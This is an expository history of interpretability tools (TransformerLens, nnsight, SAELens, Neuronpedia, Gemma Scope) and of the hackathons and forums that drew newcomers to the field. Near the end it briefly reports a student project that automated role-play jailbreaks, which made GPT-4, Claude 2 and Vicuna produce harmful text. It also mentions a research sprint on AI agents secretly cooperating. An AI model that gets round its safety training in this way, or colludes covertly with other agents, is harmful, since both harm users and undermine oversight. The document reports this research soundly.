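ARENA's interpretability exercises use TransformerLens, a free Python library for reading and changing a language model's activations. Ordinary software for running a model returns the answer and discards the activations, so without such a library, a beginner would spend the first week or more on engineering. Between 2022 and 2025, newcomers also gained remote access to very large models, a website for browsing features, and ready-made sparse autoencoders, which would be expensive to train themselves.

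### Hooks and a patching experiment

A hook is code that runs whenever a model reaches a chosen point in its computation. It receives the activation at that point and can save a copy, change some of the numbers or replace all of them. The model then continues with whatever the hook returns. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, already has hooks, but they attach to whole layers. TransformerLens attaches them to individual activations inside a layer and names each one, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` for the query vectors in layer 5 (counting from 0).

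In plain PyTorch, it is easy to forget to remove a hook, which stays in the model and distorts every later experiment. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library can attach a hook for a single run and then remove it.

Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, demonstrates it in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. One short hook sets the value vectors of a single head in GPT-2 small's first layer to zero. On a sentence from the paper that introduced GPT-2, the loss rises from 4.00 to 5.45, so the model gives the correct next token, on geometric average, less than a quarter of the probability it gave before.

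The notebook then applies activation patching to the indirect object task. The clean prompt starts "After John and Mary went to the store" and goes on "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the answer is "John". The corrupted prompt has "John gave" instead, which makes the answer "Mary". A slightly condensed version of the experiment looks like this:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

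# 1. Load the model
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")

# 2. Run the clean prompt and save every activation
_, saved = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)

# 3. Write a hook that replaces the stream at position 10
def patch(stream, hook):
    stream[:, 10, :] = saved[hook.name][:, 10, :]
    return stream

# 4. Run the corrupted prompt with the hook in layer 6
logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_prompt,
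    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_resid_pre", patch)])

# 5. Compare the two answers
john = model.to_single_token(" John")
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
print(logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary])
```

Position 10 holds the second mention of a name, the only token that differs between the prompts. Without the patch, the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The recovery score measures how far a patch moves this difference from the corrupted value towards the clean one.

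Repeating the experiment at every combination of the 12 layers and 17 token positions takes 204 runs and a few more lines of code. In the early layers, only position 10 matters. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final position, where the model uses it to predict a name. Wang and colleagues had found their S-inhibition heads in those same layers, so a beginner can locate an important step in the circuit without knowing anything about the heads in advance.

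By January 2023 StefanHex, a participant in MATS's winter 2022 program, had written a tutorial meant to get readers doing practical research in one weekend with a free Google Colab account. Its example is how a model completes a repeated name such as "Alex Hart". In GPT-2 the mechanism was spread across several layers, so the tutorial switches to one of the tiny models that Nanda had trained and included in the library. That model has only two layers, which makes the steps much clearer, and patching identifies an induction head and the earlier head it depends on. One reader found that the notebook could run out of memory on Colab and posted a fixed version.

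### The development of TransformerLens

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he was frustrated by how little free software there was for looking inside models. He modelled its main functions on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. He mainly wanted to shorten the time between having an idea and seeing a result. Wang and colleagues' public code for the indirect object circuit uses an early version of the library, then called EasyTransformer. TransformerLens's list of research that used it also includes Nanda's work on modular addition and Othello, and Joseph Bloom's ARENA capstone.

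Nanda later stepped back from the project. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, became its main maintainer in April 2024. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer recalls that the project merged about 30 contributions from some 20 people in the first month, and that many of these contributions had waited a long time for a reply. Jonah Larson, another software engineer, took over in February 2026.

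The library was popular, but its funding was uncertain. A 2025 appeal on Manifund, a site for public grant applications, was for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months. One commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta and Apollo Research. Nanda paid for the two months, and Meyer later reported having enough funding to work full time until the end of the year.

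Much of that work addressed a problem with the original design. TransformerLens had its own single transformer implementation, and contributors had to fit every new model into it. This let researchers run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model name. But each new type of model took a lot of work to add, and any small difference from the original model could cause errors. Missing models became one of the most common complaints. Version 2 supported about 200 models from roughly two dozen families.

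Larson (2026) announced version 3 that April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. This version runs the developers' own version of each model and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. Each adapter covers a whole family of models, so version 3 launched with support for 48 types of model and about 9,000 individual models.

It also reversed an older default that could surprise newcomers. Earlier versions rewrote a model's weights on loading to make it easier to analyse. Much of this concerned layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each part of the model reads it. The last step multiplies each entry of the rescaled stream x by a learned number from a list g and adds one from a list b. Since the next step is usually another multiplication by a matrix, W, and another addition, c, the two can merge:

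W(g ⊙ x + b) + c = W′x + c′

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, W′ is W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of g, and c′ is Wb + c. The predictions stay the same, but there is less to analyse.

In GPT-2 small, this rewriting reveals a constant bias towards common tokens. It favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits, which makes "John" 3.7 times as likely if everything else is equal. This difference is about a third of the average effect of the whole indirect object circuit. The bias may explain why the clean and corrupted scores above, 4.276 and −2.738, are not equal and opposite. A student who tested only sentences with "John" as the answer would overestimate how well the model does the task.

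Rewritten weights can cause problems when combined with other software. Tuned Lens, a tool that shows how a prediction changes from layer to layer, applies the final normalisation itself. According to its tutorial, users should switch this merging off so that part of the normalisation isn't applied twice. Version 3 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user selects the old treatment, so an old experiment can give different internal numbers after an upgrade even though the model's answers haven't changed.

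Large models remained difficult to run. Early versions could not split a model across several graphics processors, which in practice limited them to models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Later versions added this option, but the new loading method in version 3 did not support it at release.

### Remote experiments on very large models

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, which is too much for ten H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most university groups would struggle to run it.

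The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps such models running on shared computers at the University of Illinois and lets researchers experiment on the models for free. A team led by David Bau at Northeastern University runs it with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, which Northeastern University (2024) announced in May 2024. Researchers write their experiments with nnsight, a free library from the same team that works with almost any PyTorch network, not just transformers.

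Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate this with the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model reverse its meaning and answer "lie", for example, instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code, and adding `remote=True` sends it to NDIF. The request then goes through these steps:

1. nnsight records the researcher's instructions without running them. It turns them into a graph, which lists the operations and the points where they read from the model or write to it.
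2. It sends the graph to NDIF as text, along with the prompt.
3. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory and runs the researcher's operations between the model's own. For the largest models, each group of processors receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
4. The server sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph also lets many people safely share one copy of a model, because NDIF accepts only known operations, which cannot permanently change the model. Garcon lets researchers run any code they like on the machine that hosts the model, so each user needs a separate copy. In a patching experiment on NDIF, researchers can calculate the logit difference on the server and download only that number, which is much faster than moving large activations back and forth over the internet.

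In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, sending a request to the remote service added a roughly constant delay, but the service was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more because users didn't have to load the weights. For smaller models, speed isn't a reason to choose one library over another. When the researchers ran nnsight and TransformerLens on their own machine, the two took about the same time to patch models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but TransformerLens took three to four times as long to load them.

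When an experiment is run remotely, nothing runs until the instructions are complete, so a researcher can't look at an activation halfway through writing it, though nnsight can check array sizes beforehand. Anyone can use nnsight on their own hardware, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computers to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF also offers a browser version, Workbench, for people who don't want to write code.

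NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports use by more than 100 universities and labs, and over 1,000 research citations. It doesn't explain what counts as a user, and a citation may only mention the service, so neither number shows how many experiments people ran on the biggest models.

### Tools for sparse autoencoders

SAELens, which Bloom started, lets people train sparse autoencoders or load ones that others have trained. These small networks rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. For example, a few lines of code load an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The user then passes in an activation from that layer, a list of 2,304 numbers, and gets back a strength for each feature, nearly all of them zero. Another command turns the strengths back into 2,304 numbers, and comparing these with the originals shows how much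 the autoencoder missed. SAELens also works with activations from nnsight or plain PyTorch.

Neuronpedia, a free website, helps users work out what a feature means. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely, how often it is active and usually an automatically generated explanation. Since the strongest examples can be misleading, users can type in their own text to see whether the feature responds as expected. They can also search for features by meaning, or use a feature to steer a model and read what it writes.

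Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It soon became an online game, with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players explained neurons. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), they submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and about half scored higher than GPT-4's. The game helped with only one narrow research question, so in early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, Lin dropped it and turned the site into a general research tool. In March 2025 he published its code and more than 4 terabytes of data, covering 11 models and over 60 million features.

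### GPT-2 small and Pythia

Neuronpedia's first subject was GPT-2 small, which was also the usual choice for other researchers. It runs on almost any computer and had the best-known circuit in a real language model, so newcomers could compare their results with earlier ones. But OpenAI released only the finished model and never published its training data, which makes it a poor choice for studying how a model learns.

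EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released a set of language models called Pythia in 2023. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a public collection of text called the Pile and once on a version with duplicate documents removed. It saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Models trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order.

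Researchers can therefore look up which data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. They can study whether induction heads appear at the same time in small and large models, how many times a fact must appear in training before a model can recall it, and whether models are more likely to memorise passages that come late in training. The checkpoints would also help with problem 5.32 on Nanda's list, the idea that a smooth improvement might consist of many tiny jumps. But the later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so a small jump could go unnoticed.

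A single training run can't show whether a circuit was bound to form or formed by chance. A group at Stanford had already trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium from five random starting points each, saving 600 checkpoints per run. TransformerLens can load these checkpoints too.

### Ready-made dictionaries and circuit tracing

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model takes far more computing resources than using them. Google DeepMind trained a set for outside researchers and released it as Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. The main collection has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. The project used about 15 per cent as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B and stored around 20 pebibytes of activations, which no student project could have managed.

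That autumn, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. It covers four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with two dictionaries for each place, one of about 32,000 features and one of about 128,000. Together the dictionaries have roughly 21 million features, although many will be near-duplicates.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Besides sparse autoencoders, it includes transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using a small number of features. Transcoders are useful for tracing circuits because they show how the features going into a layer produce the features coming out.

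Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) released software for tracing how popular open-weight models reach an answer, using a method Anthropic had developed on its own models. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program built the software with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. For a given prompt, it draws an attribution graph, whose points are active features and whose lines show estimates of how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph may show features for Dallas leading to features for Texas and then to "Austin". On Neuronpedia, a beginner can make such a graph for Gemma 2 2B by typing in a prompt. Anthropic says the graphs only partly reveal the model's steps, so it is worth checking a graph by changing its features and seeing whether the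 answer changes as predicted.

### What the tools could do by late 2026

By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, including Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and held more than 5 terabytes of data. Its tools had expanded well beyond sparse autoencoders. The site's *Introduction* describes a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Users can also try natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into plain English, and the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model represents at each token. Both methods came from Anthropic and its fellows.

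Researchers now sometimes release the tools for a new method when they announce it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor results. The October announcement included the code, finished lenses and a Neuronpedia demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Five years earlier, Anthropic had publicly described its tool Garcon but did not release it.

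### The cost of convenience

Shared tools make results easier to compare and save researchers from rewriting the same code, but they also steer research towards whatever is easiest to study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and looked up the score of the largest open-weight model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Among the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used only models that scored below 40 per cent, although much better ones were available by then.

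They suggest that the difficulty of running large models is part of the reason. This explanation is plausible, although they had an interest in finding it because they had just built a service to solve that problem. There are probably other reasons too. Researchers who trace circuits by hand have good reason to choose a small model, and comparing a result with earlier work on GPT-2 small requires using GPT-2 small again.

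By 2026 newcomers had much better models to choose from, but the selection was not very varied. Of the 40 entries on Neuronpedia, 18 are versions of Google's Gemma and 12 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If two papers report the same finding about Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, it may hold for language models in general, or it may just be a result of one company's training process. If both papers use Gemma Scope, its errors may also affect both, since a feature missing from the dictionaries will be missing from both analyses. Repeating the experiment on another developer's model, with a method that doesn't depend on a dictionary, would be a better test, and TransformerLens and nnsight make that fairly easy.

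None of these tools works on closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers don't release the weights. A company could run NDIF's software on its own servers and accept experiments without revealing the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged companies to offer this. Until they do, outsiders have to study open-weight models and hope that their findings carry over to closed ones.

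## Hackathons, forums and chat groups

Newcomers without an institution needed research partners and readers as well as software. From November 2022, they could try a project with strangers at weekend hackathons. They could then publish the result on the forum LessWrong without asking permission. Some kept in touch between events through chat groups.

### A weekend of research

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that works mostly online, held its first interpretability hackathon on 11–13 November 2022. Teams of up to six worked online or at sites in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta, and submitted a PDF report on Sunday afternoon. In its announcement, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, Apart welcomed people who couldn't program and people with only a few hours to spare. Participants in Apart's previous hackathon worked for 17 hours on average.

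The organisers supplied starter code so teams wouldn't spend the weekend setting up software. Nanda gave a 90-minute introduction using EasyTransformer, the early version of TransformerLens. People without a team could look for one on Apart's Discord chat server.

Apart's 2022 interpretability hackathon, called Alignment Jam, drew 147 sign-ups, and about 70 of those people submitted a total of 25 projects, according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*. Participants did the first round of judging. Each had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others to rate, which made it harder to vote only for friends. Relevance to safety counted double, while interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility counted once each. Nanda and Apart's Esben Kran then chose the winners of $2,200 in prizes.

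The prizes were small, but the winners also got written comments from Nanda. Alex Foote had built a tool that strips a text down to the few words that make a neuron activate. Nanda loved the idea but spotted a mistake. In a GPT-style model, a neuron's activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so removing later words has no effect on it. A beginner working alone could easily have missed this.

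A second hackathon in January 2023 produced 15 projects from 11 sites and online teams, according to *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits*. By then Nanda had begun publishing his 200 problems, and the event page, Alignment Jam (2023), listed them as a source of ideas.

### The "an" neuron

One of the winning teams in January studied how GPT-2 predicts "an" rather than "a", a choice that depends on the following word, which the model hasn't written yet. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) describe how hard it was to find a suitable prompt. They gave up on GPT-2 small and switched to GPT-2 large. Given a sentence about a pear followed by the similar "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the larger model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an".

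Miller and Neo then used activation patching on the two prompts. Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31 recovered 49 per cent of the logit difference between "an" and "a". When they patched that layer's neurons one at a time, neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent, so the rest of the layer added nothing on this prompt. Nanda had not seen anyone seriously apply patching to single neurons before, and was surprised that it worked.

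The neuron's weights suggest how it does this. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation a, to the residual stream. The model computes the logit of "an" by taking the dot product of the final stream with that token's own vector, u. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the neuron therefore contributes directly

a × (w · u)

Miller and Neo called w · u the neuron's "congruence" with the token. Neuron 892 had by far the highest congruence with "an" of any neuron in the model. They also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and found that the more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction. But the model predicted "an" only 1,500 times, although it occurred 12,000 times in the text. Other neurons may also contribute to predicting "an".

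High congruence with one token doesn't guarantee a neuron with one job. The neuron that Miller and Neo found for "though" also predicted "however".

Nanda found the patching result convincing and the other evidence weaker, and encouraged the pair to write a blog post. He also thought they undersold the work by writing in their summary that the neuron "encodes for" the word "an", which sounds as if the neuron responds to the word rather than predicting it. The improved version went up on 11 February, about three weeks after the hackathon, according to LessWrong's *Apart Research* page.

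### Loud facts

A winning project from November took longer and became a conventional paper. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates tested ROME, a method from the 2022 study of where GPT models store facts. ROME changes a fact in a language model by editing the weights of one MLP layer. After the team edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called such edits "loud facts".

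The usual test for side effects missed this because its prompts didn't mention the subject of the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited fact in front of every test prompt. For example, if the edit made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the new prompt stated this and then asked for Montesquieu's native language. The score is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the right answer, here French, to the edited one. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the results were:

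| Editing method | Usual test | Edited fact placed first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model's score also falls on the new test, by 0.20, so part of the drop comes from the wording of the prompts. But ROME's score falls by 0.46, more than twice as much.

The score compares only two possible answers, so it would miss an edit that also made "Vatican" more likely. The researchers therefore added a measure of how much the edit changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

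NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit, and P*(w) is its probability afterwards. The measure is zero if the probabilities don't change. Putting the edited fact first raised the measure about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning.

The paper came out in May 2023, six months after the hackathon. Kran, who had judged the original project, and Fazl Barez, who had helped organise the event, were among the co-authors. The team had found the problem in a weekend, but testing it on three models and thousands of edits took much more work, as well as help from more experienced people.

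### Publishing on a forum

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and post there. Readers vote posts up or down, and a post's score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays it. The Alignment Forum, a more specialised sister site, accepts posts only from members, who can also promote posts from LessWrong.

Miller and Neo's post received 143 points and 23 comments. One reader asked why the neuron seemed to account for only 0.4 of a logit difference of about 1.5. Miller and Neo replied that the two graphs used different scales, and they added an explanation to the post. The comments also included a criticism of congruence, which a conference reviewer might have made too, but usually months later. Doubling a neuron's output weights and halving its activation would double its congruence without changing its effect on the prediction. Miller and Neo accepted that they hadn't looked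 closely at the input weights, which help to set the activation.

Some forum users thought this system was better than academic publishing. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a former neuroscientist called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". But a forum doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will read a post, and careful work on a dull subject may get no comments. No one has to check whether the author has cited earlier research, either. LessWrong also holds an annual review of posts that are at least a year old, to pick around fifty that have lasted well.

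Researchers elsewhere were also unlikely to find forum posts. Academic search engines often miss them, and some people who summarise research for governments and companies exclude anything those engines don't index. One solution was to put the work on arXiv, the free archive where most machine learning papers first appear, but this could be difficult. When Nanda submitted his original post on modular addition, arXiv's moderators first rejected a PDF of the web page as a "blog post", then rejected a properly formatted version without explanation. Another forum author recorded spending 89 hours turning a post into a paper.

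The expanded study of modular addition and the paper on indirect objects both appeared at ICLR in 2023. More of the community's work then went to conferences, mainly general machine learning ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that few of the community's researchers submitted to the specialised tracks for language research, partly because of preprint rules that the organisers have since dropped.

### Whether to publish at all

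Conference papers also reach people who are trying to make AI more powerful. In early 2023, some safety researchers worried about H3, a new language model design that drew on research into induction heads. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalls that this worry helped prompt an article he wrote with Marius Hobbhahn, though he didn't think H3 was strong evidence either way.

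In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan argued that interpretability had so far contributed very little to AI's abilities, most of which came from broad insights and trial and error. But they expected this to change if the field succeeded, because an insight good enough to make models safer would probably also help make them more capable. They recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

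Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted researchers to prepare for more secrecy. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023), he agreed that the field needed to grow and that secrecy would slow it down. But he expected interpretability to seriously improve AI's abilities before it was good enough to prevent a disaster. He preferred a network of researchers in different organisations who would share results only with one another and promise not to use them to build stronger models.

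A commenter called 1a3orn replied that secrecy seems to have little downside only to people who expect one big insight to solve interpretability. If progress depends on better tools, 1a3orn argued, thousands of people need to use the software, complain about it and fix it. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's article also disagreed about recruitment. James Payor admired Anthropic's transformer papers but thought publishing them had probably done harm, and preferred to recruit people through selective workshops. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued that academics would publish something anyway, so it was better to draw them into interpretability.

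Nanda thought choosing what to study mattered more than deciding what to publish. He often met beginners who were very worried about speeding up AI, and told them to relax. He wrote that an unsupervised first project would probably not produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance".

Soares's network would also have hurt newcomers, who had few ways to earn its members' trust except by publishing, and who learned from papers and code that the network might have kept private. The field instead became more open. Soares's worry had some basis, though. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a later essay from Stanford, credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models, and counts this in the field's favour.

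### Chat groups and collaborations

Saphra and Wiegreffe mention chat groups including a reading group on Discord and a Slack workspace called Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability. Members of the Slack group commented on Jay Bailey's spreadsheet of Nanda's 200 problems. EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, began as a Discord server in 2020, and volunteers could join its projects there.

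Hoagy Cunningham's work in 2023 shows how these places overlapped. That spring, Cunningham and Wagner wrote *AutoInterpret* for Apart's Interpretability Hackathon 2.0. *AutoInterpret* used GPT-3.5 to guess what a neuron in GPT-2 large responds to. Each guess was a yes-or-no condition on the recent text, such as the hypothetical condition that it mentions a date. The system checked how well the answers matched the neuron's activity, then tried to improve the guess. Later that year, Cunningham and four others wrote one of the papers that drew many newcomers to sparse autoencoders. Three of the five listed EleutherAI as an affiliation.

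Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, released two trained networks and challenged people to work out both the rule behind the training labels and how the networks computed their answers. Casper (2023) explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted a test that hadn't been chosen to suit the methods. Stefan Heimersheim, who had written the weekend patching tutorial under the name StefanHex, teamed up with Hobbhahn to work on both challenges at an Apart hackathon, as StefanHex (2023) describes in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*.

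Casper accepted both solutions, although one was incomplete by the original rules. The pair explained how the network worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the exact labelling rule from it. At their request, Casper and Nanda gave the $1,500 in prize money to a charity.

### Who stayed

LessWrong and Apart Research are still active in late 2026, though Apart warned in 2025 that its work would stop that June without new funding. Apart's hackathons now cover many subjects besides mechanistic interpretability. In October 2026, for example, Apart asked participants in its *AI Collusion Research Sprint* to study when AI agents secretly cooperate.

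Apart has also added more support after the hackathon weekend. In 2023 it started a fellowship, which now lasts four to six months and aims to produce a conference paper. In late 2024 it added the Studio, where teams spend four to six weeks turning a hackathon idea into a research proposal. Apart Research estimates the cost at about $12,500 for a hackathon with more than 300 people, $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each fellow. The hackathons are therefore a cheap way to identify people who merit the more expensive support.

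By November 2025, Apart had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 project reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers. It also reported 30 placements at AI safety organisations and similar employers. Those placements equal at most 0.6 per cent of hackathon participants, or 29 per cent of fellows if all of them went to fellows. The true share who moved into AI safety is probably higher, because Apart kept limited records of participants at local sites, and the organisers of those sites report further career changes. These totals cover all of Apart's subjects, so they don't show how many people stayed in interpretability.

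The only figures specific to interpretability come from a survey straight after the November 2022 hackathon. On average, the 28 respondents put their chance of working on interpretability at 60 per cent, up from 52.5 per cent. They were already quite likely to enter the field, and the survey had no follow-up.

Other hackathons have attracted people with much less experience. At a later Apart event in Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research, according to *Running the Bogota hub*.

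## Why interpretability became the usual first project in AI safety

In 2023, newcomers to AI safety who could choose their own first project usually chose interpretability. At the ARENA course that ended that June, 14 of the 16 final projects were about it. The person who published this count thought too many beginners were doing interpretability, but the count is consistent with the organisers' account. O'Rourke and McDougall describe four projects that particularly impressed them, three of which involved examining the inside of a model. Still, this evidence comes from a single course, whose participants had recently spent eight days studying interpretability.

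Apart's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons, according to Esben Kran of Apart. The comparison leaves out a hackathon on governance, and it is unclear whether "participants" means everyone who signed up or only the smaller number who submitted a project. The series was also too young to justify two decimal places. But the figure is some evidence of what people already wanted to work on, since they sign up for a hackathon before it has taught them anything.

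Students at three ML4Good bootcamps, which introduce people to AI safety, also started out interested in interpretability. ML4Good had borrowed some of ARENA's teaching material, so this evidence is not entirely independent.

MATS is weaker evidence of newcomers' preferences. In summer 2023, about a fifth of its final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The following winter, 52 per cent of presentations featured interpretability research, according to MATS's review of the program by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

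The two figures measure different things, so they don't establish that the share more than doubled in half a year. The summer figure is the share of projects that were on mechanistic interpretability. The winter figure is the share of presentations that featured interpretability of any kind, including presentations mainly about something else. That same winter, interpretability made up 44 per cent of scholars' research, and roughly 8 of the 23 mentors (35 per cent) worked on mechanistic interpretability. The winter figure can therefore vary by 17 percentage points depending on the measure.

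Many MATS scholars also had limited freedom to choose their research. In the summer of 2023, only about a quarter had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one. The MATS figures therefore partly reflect which mentors the program accepted.

### Whether it remained the default

From the winter of 2023 to 2024, MATS gave figures that are easier to compare:

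| MATS program | Interpretability | Largest other area |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24, scholars' research | 44% | Evaluations and demonstrations, 18% |
| Summer 2024, planned research | 35% | Oversight and control, 27% |
| Winter 2024–25, scholars by mentor's area | 23% | Oversight and control, 31% |

Oversight here means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Interpretability's share roughly halved in a year, and MATS had intended it to fall. Rocket and colleagues had planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

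Interest in interpretability fell much less than the number of places. When MATS planned its summer 2024 programme, interpretability was still the most popular area among both applicants and potential mentors. For winter 2024 to 2025, 87 potential mentors applied, and 24 of them (28 per cent) worked on interpretability, more than on any other area. MATS accepted 7 of those 24, compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control. Hostility to interpretability is unlikely to explain the lower acceptance rate, because 5 of the 12 advisers who rated the mentors worked on mechanistic interpretability themselves.

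By the summer of 2026, interpretability no longer drew the most applicants, at least among people who got through the early rounds of selection. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of MATS applications, counts 604 people who applied to at least one interpretability mentor or team, compared with 627 for control and oversight and 699 for tests of dangerous capabilities. Many people appear in more than one group, so these numbers can't be turned into shares. They also leave out applicants to Neel Nanda, who selected his scholars separately. Including them would probably have raised the interpretability figure. Interpretability was still the hardest of the three to get into, with mentors shortlisting 6.8 per cent of their applicants, compared with 8.6 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 9.4 per cent for control and oversight.

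### What other first projects required

O'Rourke and McDougall gave several reasons for teaching so much interpretability, including quick feedback, many open problems, and little need for computing power or prior knowledge. The usual starter problems run in a free online notebook, but the main alternatives were cheap too. Theory needs no computing power, and a beginner can evaluate a company's model over the internet without special hardware.

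One of the four projects that impressed the ARENA organisers shows that beginners in 2023 could do safety research other than interpretability without training large models. The group automated a way of getting chatbots to ignore their safety training by having them play a character. They tested the method on 43 categories of misuse, and it made GPT-4, Claude 2 and the open-weight model Vicuna 33B produce harmful text. The cost of computing may explain why beginners avoided training large models, but it doesn't explain why they preferred interpretability to this kind of work.

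Quick feedback is a better explanation for the gap between interpretability and theory. Someone who patches an activation sees within minutes whether the model's answer changes. By contrast, in Raemon and Kwa (2023), *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalls that his theory project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute produced too few concrete problems and had "a severe lack of feedback loops". He cut his hours partly for this reason. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, its leader's unusual methods and poor communication, so some of the trouble may have been specific to that project.

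Evaluations also give quick feedback, but in 2023 beginners had less help getting started with them. They had to decide which danger to test for, work out what a dangerous model would do, and then build the test. ARENA did not add a week on evaluating language models until September 2024.

Once that week existed, participants thought evaluations were quicker to learn than interpretability. ARENA reports that participants in autumn 2025 estimated they would have needed 1.5 weeks to learn its evaluation material on their own, compared with 3.5 weeks for interpretability. The next group estimated 1.6 and 3.2 weeks. These are guesses, and the evaluation material may cover less, but they make it hard to argue that beginners chose interpretability because it was easy. A shortage of teaching probably held evaluations back more than their difficulty did.

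Governance projects often require no programming, but they could take much longer than interpretability projects. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought someone with no background could advance knowledge of a governance question within six months. Nanda's easiest interpretability problems were meant to take a few days to two weeks. Governance mentors were also scarcer. MATS brought in at least four in summer 2024, when it widened its range of research. Several ARENA participants in 2023 left the course more interested in governance than when they arrived, so a lack of interest was not the main obstacle.

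### Teaching material and the people nearby

There is good evidence that teaching material helped make interpretability the usual first project. Interpretability had Nanda's guides and problem lists, free software and ARENA's exercises before most other areas had anything similar. O'Rourke and McDougall said this abundance was part of the reason for the subject's popularity, although this reflected badly on the balance of their own course. The material also reached far more people than the course did. By 2023, ARENA's Slack group had more than 300 members, and the organisers of a planned interpretability program in Southeast Asia had asked about using the exercises.

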